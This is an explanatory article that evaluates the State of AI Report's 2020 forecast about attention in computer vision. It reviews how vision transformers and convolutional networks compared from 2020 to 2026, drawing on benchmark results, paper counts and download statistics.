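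These cases change the overall record only a little. The publishers counted 33 hits through the 2026 report, a hit rate of 48%, or 57% if each partial counts as half a hit. Downgrading the two doubtful hits to partials would reduce these figures to 45% and 56%. The 2020 list did better than average, with five hits, one partial and two misses, and would still have four hits after the change. The publishers are also not always generous, since they gave only two of their ten 2025 forecasts a full hit.

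Readers have to take less on trust with the attention forecast than with most of the others, because the scores and dates are public. Generous grading of other forecasts is a good reason to check this one, and the evidence supports its grade.

### What did forecasters expect at the time?

One outside estimate of how hard the 2020 list was comes from Metaculus' *How many State of AI Report 2020 predictions will be judged true* (2020), which asked users of a public forecasting site how many of the eight forecasts the authors would judge correct. The median answer among 31 participants was about four, with the middle half of the distribution running from three to just under five. The authors judged five correct, so the list did slightly better than expected.

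The median of four out of eight reveals almost nothing about the attention forecast in particular, because the question covered the whole list and gave no probability for any single item. Forecasters could have thought this one nearly certain or quite unlikely. The question also opened on 10 November 2020, more than a month after the ViT paper became public, so anyone following the field already had strong evidence. Forecasters were also predicting what the report's authors would decide, so they could allow for lenient grading.

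### From "state of the art" to "take over"

Later descriptions of the forecast changed its claim. VentureBeat wrote that Hogarth and Benaich had expected transformers to branch out into computer vision applications, and that Google had made this come true with ViT. This version is weaker than the original, since a model can be useful in vision without setting a record. DETR had already brought transformers into object detection before the forecast.

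In 2026, State of AI Report described the forecast more broadly, as a prediction that attention-based networks "would take over computer vision", and called it probably its most consequential. The 2020 forecast did not cover adoption. A model can set a record by beating the others on one benchmark, but a method takes over a field only when most researchers and companies adopt it for most tasks, which could happen years later or not at all.

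Hogarth and Benaich did not describe a takeover in 2021 either. Slide 17 of that year's report is headed "MLPs and CNNs make a comeback", where MLPs are whole networks of feed-forward layers. On it they wrote that well-trained CNNs could compete with transformers on several vision and language tasks. Slide 12 features SEER, a CNN from Facebook that learned from a billion unlabelled Instagram images. They wrote that it comfortably beat all existing models trained without labels, scoring 84.2% on ImageNet. If the forecast had been that attention would take over vision by October 2021, their own slides would have supported a grade of partial at best.

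The 2026 page also gives a different reason for grading the forecast correct. It cites the ViT paper as showing that a pure transformer could "match or outperform" leading CNNs, and no longer mentions first place on ImageNet. This description of the paper is accurate and avoids the error about CoAtNet. But matching the leader falls short of what was forecast, so the older evidence, once corrected, supports the grade better.

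Benaich was more modest in remarks published in January 2022, soon after the grading. He called the spread of transformers to almost every other machine learning task the year's most surprising outcome. He and Hogarth had predicted the move into vision, he said, "but we didn't think it would expand into chemistry and biology". Their 2020 list did include a forecast about biology, though it did not mention attention. It said that DeepMind would make a major breakthrough beyond AlphaFold, its system for predicting the shapes of proteins. DeepMind did so with AlphaFold 2, which used an attention-based model where the first AlphaFold had used convolution.

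## How quickly, and how far, did transformers displace convolutional networks?

In late 2020, ViT was hard to use widely because it relied on Google's private data and because attention required a lot of computation on large images. Teams at Facebook and Microsoft had dealt with both problems by March 2021.

### Training on ImageNet alone

*Training data-efficient image transformers & distillation through attention* (Touvron, Cord and colleagues, 2020) introduced DeiT, a model with the same architecture as ViT-Base but a different training method. Training used only ImageNet's 1.3 million photographs and took 53 hours on one machine with eight graphics processors. DeiT reached 81.8% accuracy, and 83.1% after fine-tuning on larger images. Google's researchers had reached 77.9% with the same architecture and photographs.

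Most of the gain came from data augmentation, which alters the training images so that the network rarely trains on the same picture twice. Mixup blends two images and their labels, CutMix pastes part of one image into another, and repeated augmentation puts three altered copies of each image into a batch. Accuracy fell from 81.8% to 75.8% without Mixup and CutMix, and to 76.5% without repeated augmentation. The team also cut the weight decay from 0.3 to 0.05. The recipe was fragile. Two test runs that each left out one other technique ended below 5% accuracy, possibly because the remaining settings no longer suited them. Nearly all of these techniques came from earlier work on CNNs.

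The team then added distillation, in which a student network learns from the outputs of a trained teacher. DeiT's input gets one more learned vector, the distillation token, next to the class token. The class token has to predict the true label $y$, and the distillation token has to predict the label $y_t$ that the teacher chose:

$$\mathcal{L} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{CE}(\psi(Z_{\text{class}}),\, y) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{CE}(\psi(Z_{\text{distill}}),\, y_t)$$

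Here $Z$ holds the scores for each class, $\psi$ is the softmax, and CE (cross-entropy) is a penalty that grows as the model's probability for the target label falls. At test time DeiT adds the two sets of probabilities. With longer training and larger images, this version reached 85.2%. The best CNN trained without extra data in the team's comparison scored 85.8%, but DeiT processed images more than three times as fast.

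The best teachers were CNNs. One with 80.0% accuracy produced a student with 82.7%, whereas a transformer teacher with 81.8% produced a student with 81.9%. Touvron and colleagues thought the student was probably picking up the CNN's inductive bias. Distillation reduced the share of test images that DeiT and the CNN classified differently from 13.3% to 10.2%, which partly supports this explanation, although any student that imitates a teacher should come to agree with it more. DeiT had shown that a transformer didn't need Google's data, but its best version still relied on a CNN during training.

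### Larger images, detection and segmentation

Liu, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Swin Transformer*, reduced the cost of attention by confining it to small windows. Swin starts with patches of 4 by 4 pixels, much finer than ViT's, and groups them into windows of 7 by 7 patches. Each patch attends only to the 49 patches in its own window. For an image of $h$ by $w$ patches, vectors of length $C$ and windows $M$ patches wide, the costs of one attention layer are

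$$\Omega_{\text{global}} = 4hwC^2 + 2(hw)^2C, \qquad \Omega_{\text{window}} = 4hwC^2 + 2M^2hwC$$

The term $4hwC^2$ counts the computation for the learned matrices, and the other term counts the computation for comparing patches and averaging their values. A 224-by-224 image has 3,136 of these patches, so windows reduce the computation for comparing and averaging by a factor of 64. Doubling the image's width and height multiplies that computation by 16 with global attention but only by 4 with windows, the same factor by which the number of pixels grows.

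Fixed windows would stop neighbouring patches on opposite sides of a border from exchanging information. Every second layer therefore shifts the grid by three patches in each direction, so that the new windows straddle the old borders. Without the shift, the smallest model, Swin-T, scored 1.1 points lower on ImageNet and 2.8 points lower in object detection. Giving each patch its own sliding window, as in a convolutional filter, produced about the same accuracy but made the whole network 1.5 times slower, even with optimised code.

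Swin also merges each two-by-two block of patches into one between stages, so deeper layers describe larger areas at lower resolution. ResNets reduce resolution in the same steps, so developers could replace the CNN in existing detectors with Swin. Liu and colleagues did this with four detectors. Swin-T beat ResNet-50 by 3.4 to 4.2 points of average precision, a score that reflects both how many objects a detector finds and how well its boxes fit. Swin-T ran somewhat slower in all four detectors.

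The largest Swin reached 58.7 on COCO, 2.7 points above the previous best, a CNN. On ADE20K, a segmentation dataset with 150 classes, it scored 53.5%, measured as the overlap between predicted and true regions divided by their combined area. The previous best model on ADE20K, at 50.3%, already used a transformer. *Rethinking Semantic Segmentation from a Sequence-to-Sequence Perspective with Transformers* (Zheng, Lu and colleagues, 2020) had introduced that model in December, about two months after ViT.

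In May 2021, *Segmenter* (Strudel, Garcia and colleagues, 2021) showed that segmentation doesn't need Swin's windows, reaching 53.63% on ADE20K with a plain ViT. Its decoder adds one learned vector per class, passes these and the patch vectors through more transformer layers, and multiplies each class vector by each patch vector to get a mask for the class. Shrinking the base model's patches from 32 pixels to 8 raised its score from 43.1% to 49.5% but cut its speed from 516 images a second to 7.

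Strudel and colleagues reported that Segmenter beat the best convolutional method by 5.3 points. The comparison favoured Segmenter because it was pre-trained on ImageNet-21k, while the strongest CNN in Swin's results table, which scored 48.4%, was not.

### How much of the lead came from attention?

One of Swin's experiments suggested that attention explained only part of its accuracy. Liu and colleagues removed the comparison of queries with keys and kept only learned weights that depended on the offset between two patches. Each layer then worked much like a fixed filter, yet Swin-T scored 79.3% on ImageNet, down from 81.3%, and lost only 2.3 points in detection.

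In *A ConvNet for the 2020s*, Zhuang Liu and colleagues changed a ResNet-50 one step at a time to resemble Swin-T, without adding attention and while keeping the amount of computation roughly the same. They called the final network ConvNeXt.

| Change | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original ResNet-50 | 76.1% |
| Training recipe close to DeiT's and Swin's | 78.8% |
| More of the layers in the third stage | 79.4% |
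| Input cut into 4-by-4 patches | 79.5% |
| Separate filters for each channel, and a wider network | 80.5% |
| Blocks that widen in the middle | 80.6% |
| Filtering moved to the start of each block | 79.9% |
| Filters enlarged from 3 by 3 to 7 by 7 | 80.6% |
| Fewer activation functions | 81.3% |
| Fewer normalisation layers, of the transformer's type | 81.5% |
| Separate layers for reducing resolution | 82.0% |
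| Swin-T, for comparison | 81.3% |

The new training recipe alone closed 2.7 points of the 5.2-point gap between the original ResNet-50 and Swin-T, so part of transformers' advantage in many earlier comparisons came from how they were trained. ConvNeXt-T also matched Swin-T in a detector where Swin-T had beaten ResNet-50 by about four points. After pre-training on ImageNet-21k, the large ConvNeXt led the large Swin by 0.2 points on ImageNet, 0.9 on COCO detection and 0.2 on ADE20K segmentation, and ran slightly faster.

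These margins look more like a draw than a victory for convolution. ConvNeXt's design came from transformers, although Liu pointed out that CNN researchers had already tried each element separately. The experiments also stopped at 14 million pre-training images, whereas ViT's advantage was expected to appear with hundreds of millions.

Smith, Brock and colleagues (2023), in *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale*, tested that larger scale. They took NFNet, the CNN that had scored 89.2% in 2021, left its architecture unchanged and pre-trained it on JFT-4B, about four billion labelled images held by Google. Its error on unseen images fell along a straight line when plotted against computation on logarithmic axes, the same pattern that researchers had found in transformer language models. After fine-tuning on ImageNet, the largest NFNet compared with published transformers as follows:

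| Model | Type | Pre-training data | ImageNet accuracy | Estimated TPUv4-core-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NFNet-F7+ | CNN | JFT-4B | 90.3% | 110,000 |
| ViT-g/14 | Transformer | JFT-3B | 90.2% | 120,000 |
| SoViT-400m/14 | Transformer | JFT-3B | 90.3% | 130,000 |
| ViT-G/14 | Transformer | JFT-3B | 90.45% | 280,000 |

Repeated augmentation during fine-tuning raised the NFNet's accuracy to 90.4%, so a CNN trained on JFT-3B in 2021 would probably have done about as well as ViT-G/14.

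The comparison was not perfectly even, because the NFNet had a larger dataset and its code suited the TPUv4 chip. On the older TPUv3, it would have needed about 250,000 core-hours (the paper prints "250", evidently leaving out the thousands), against 210,000 for ViT-g/14 and 230,000 for SoViT. The team also fine-tuned only on ImageNet, so the result doesn't extend to detection, segmentation or models that also handle text. Within those limits, it supports Smith and colleagues' conclusion that computation and data matter more than the choice between two sensible architectures.

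### Why transformers kept spreading

Researchers had little reason to go back to CNNs that only matched transformers' accuracy on ImageNet, because transformers had other advantages. One was masked pre-training, which had brought only a small gain in Google's early attempt with ViT. Benaich and Hogarth (2022), in *State of AI Report 2022*, described a better version from Meta that hid about 75% of each image in large patches and trained a ViT-Huge to fill them in. After fine-tuning, the model reached 87.8% accuracy using only ImageNet images. The largest ConvNeXt got the same score with 11 times as many images, all of them labelled.

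Masking suits a transformer because the encoder can leave the hidden patches out of its sequence, which saves most of the computation. An ordinary convolution operates on a complete grid, but in 2023 ConvNeXt V2 used convolutions that skip the hidden areas, so the transformer's advantage was mostly that it could use masking earlier and more easily.

Transformers also made it easier to combine images with text. A ViT turns a picture into a sequence of vectors, the form of input a language model already takes, and the same code and hardware can serve both. Smith and colleagues conceded this point while arguing that CNNs were just as accurate.

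Even so, in the same 2022 report, Benaich and Hogarth did not expect CNN use to fall as abruptly as recurrent network use had in language processing, especially in smaller applications.

### Research papers and downloads

Research on vision transformers grew quickly. *A Survey of Visual Transformers* covered more than a hundred models about a year after ViT appeared. In medical imaging, *Vision Transformers in Medical Computer Vision* (2022) counted more than 50 papers from 2021. *AI's Eyes Evolve*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reported well over 17,000 vision transformer papers in 2022 and described combining attention with convolution as a major theme.

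Such counts leave out papers on CNNs, so they can show that transformer research grew but not that it displaced CNN research. Bouzidi and colleagues (2024) compared the two in *Convolutional Neural Networks and Vision Transformers for Fashion MNIST Classification* by counting image classification papers from 2018 to 2024, and found transformers gaining on CNNs. However, they counted ResNet, VGG, DenseNet and other CNNs separately, so ViT could overtake each of them and still appear in fewer papers than CNNs as a whole.

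*Vision Language Models* (2025) analysed 26,104 abstracts from three leading conferences between 2023 and 2025. It describes the field as having consolidated around large pre-trained models, including ViT backbones, with many papers now focused on combining images and text. Its categories are topics such as video, 3D and efficiency, so it is better evidence of what researchers work on than of which networks they use.

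Download counts are a closer measure of practical use, and they give mixed evidence. Bourdois (2025) examined 36 billion downloads from Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models, in *Model statistics of the 50 most downloaded entities on Hugging Face*. Vision models accounted for 21% of them. The most downloaded was OpenAI's CLIP, which learns to match pictures with captions and normally uses a ViT as its image encoder. CLIP and its derivatives made up most downloads of vision models with 100 million to 500 million weights. Among vision models with fewer than 100 million weights, most downloads were of ordinary image classifiers.

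Many of those small classifiers are CNNs. The newsletter article *How One Person Can Drive Enormous Change* reported that MobileNetV3, ResNet-50 and ResNet-18 dominated use of timm, a popular library of vision models, in February 2025. All three are CNNs designed in 2019 or earlier. This fits the expectation that CNNs would last longest in small applications.

Downloads are still an imperfect measure of deployment. An automated test that fetches a model every night is counted each time, but a camera maker can ship a model in a million devices after a single download. Models that companies build and run privately don't appear in the figures. The figures do show that CNNs remained in heavy use more than four years after ViT, when most research attention had moved elsewhere.

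### The division of work in 2025 and 2026

Transformers lead most clearly among general-purpose backbones, which developers train once and reuse for many tasks. *DINOv3* (Siméoni and colleagues, 2025) reports state-of-the-art results on many vision tasks without fine-tuning the image encoder. The main model is a ViT with seven billion weights, more than ten times as many as ViT-Huge. Meta trained it without labels on 1.689 billion images from public Instagram posts. When large models are trained this way for a long time, their patch features tend to lose the detail that segmentation depends on. DINOv3 adds a training objective to counter this by preserving the pattern of similarities between patches.

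ViTs are also the usual reference point for new work. *Do Vision Transformers Need All-to-All Attention?* (2026) lists backbones it describes as widely used, including CLIP, two of its successors and DINOv2, all in ViT form. A paper about making ViTs more efficient would choose ViTs for comparison, so the list is only weak evidence about the whole field.

Models that combine vision and language do not need a pure ViT as their encoder. *Do VLMs Need Vision Transformers?* (2026) tested different encoders in the same vision-language model. Each encoder was trained on ImageNet and supplied 196 vectors per image. They included ViT, the hybrid MaxViT, and two networks based on state-space models, which carry a running summary along the sequence so that computation grows only linearly with its length. Among the ViTs and MaxViTs, those with higher ImageNet accuracy consistently gave worse results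 in the combined model. The tie between CNNs and transformers on ImageNet is therefore weak evidence about which would make the better encoder here, and this comparison did not include a pure CNN.

CNNs and transformers compete more evenly in real-time object detection. The YOLO family, long the standard choice, began as fast CNNs, and its recent versions add some attention. In 2025 Roboflow released RF-DETR, which combines a DINOv2 backbone with a detection stage derived from DETR. The company reported more than 60 points of average precision on COCO at real-time speed. Detectors like this can benefit from the large-scale pre-training of ViTs.

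CNNs have kept their lead for longer in medical segmentation. In 2024 the developers of nnU-Net, a widely used convolutional system, retested newer rivals under equal conditions and found that well-configured CNNs were still the most accurate. Medical datasets are often small, which makes CNNs' built-in assumptions about images more valuable, and three-dimensional scans are so large that global attention requires a lot of computation.

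Work on CNN design also continues. *VisionHOPE* (2026) lists new convolutional backbones from 2022 to 2025 as evidence that combining nearby information remains competitive. But comparisons across types of network are still narrow. According to *What Does the Encoder Actually Decide?* (2026), researchers usually compare backbones on ImageNet and only occasionally on COCO or ADE20K. That paper tests them on separating trees from their background and estimating depth, where thin branches make precise location important.

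On small devices, convolution remains a standard choice even for developers whose best model is a transformer. Meta used its seven-billion-weight ViT as a teacher for smaller ViTs and for four ConvNeXt models with 29 million to 198 million weights. Five years earlier, its researchers had used a CNN to teach DeiT. *Rethinking Feature Conditioning for Robust Forged Media Detection* (2026) describes the ConvNeXt versions as designed to run on-device and uses two of them to detect faked images, training only a linear layer on top. Meta released both types at similar sizes, so researchers can also compare ViTs and ConvNeXts that had the same teacher. *UltraBench 2* (2026) does this on ultrasound images with a ViT of 86 million weights and a ConvNeXt of 89 million.
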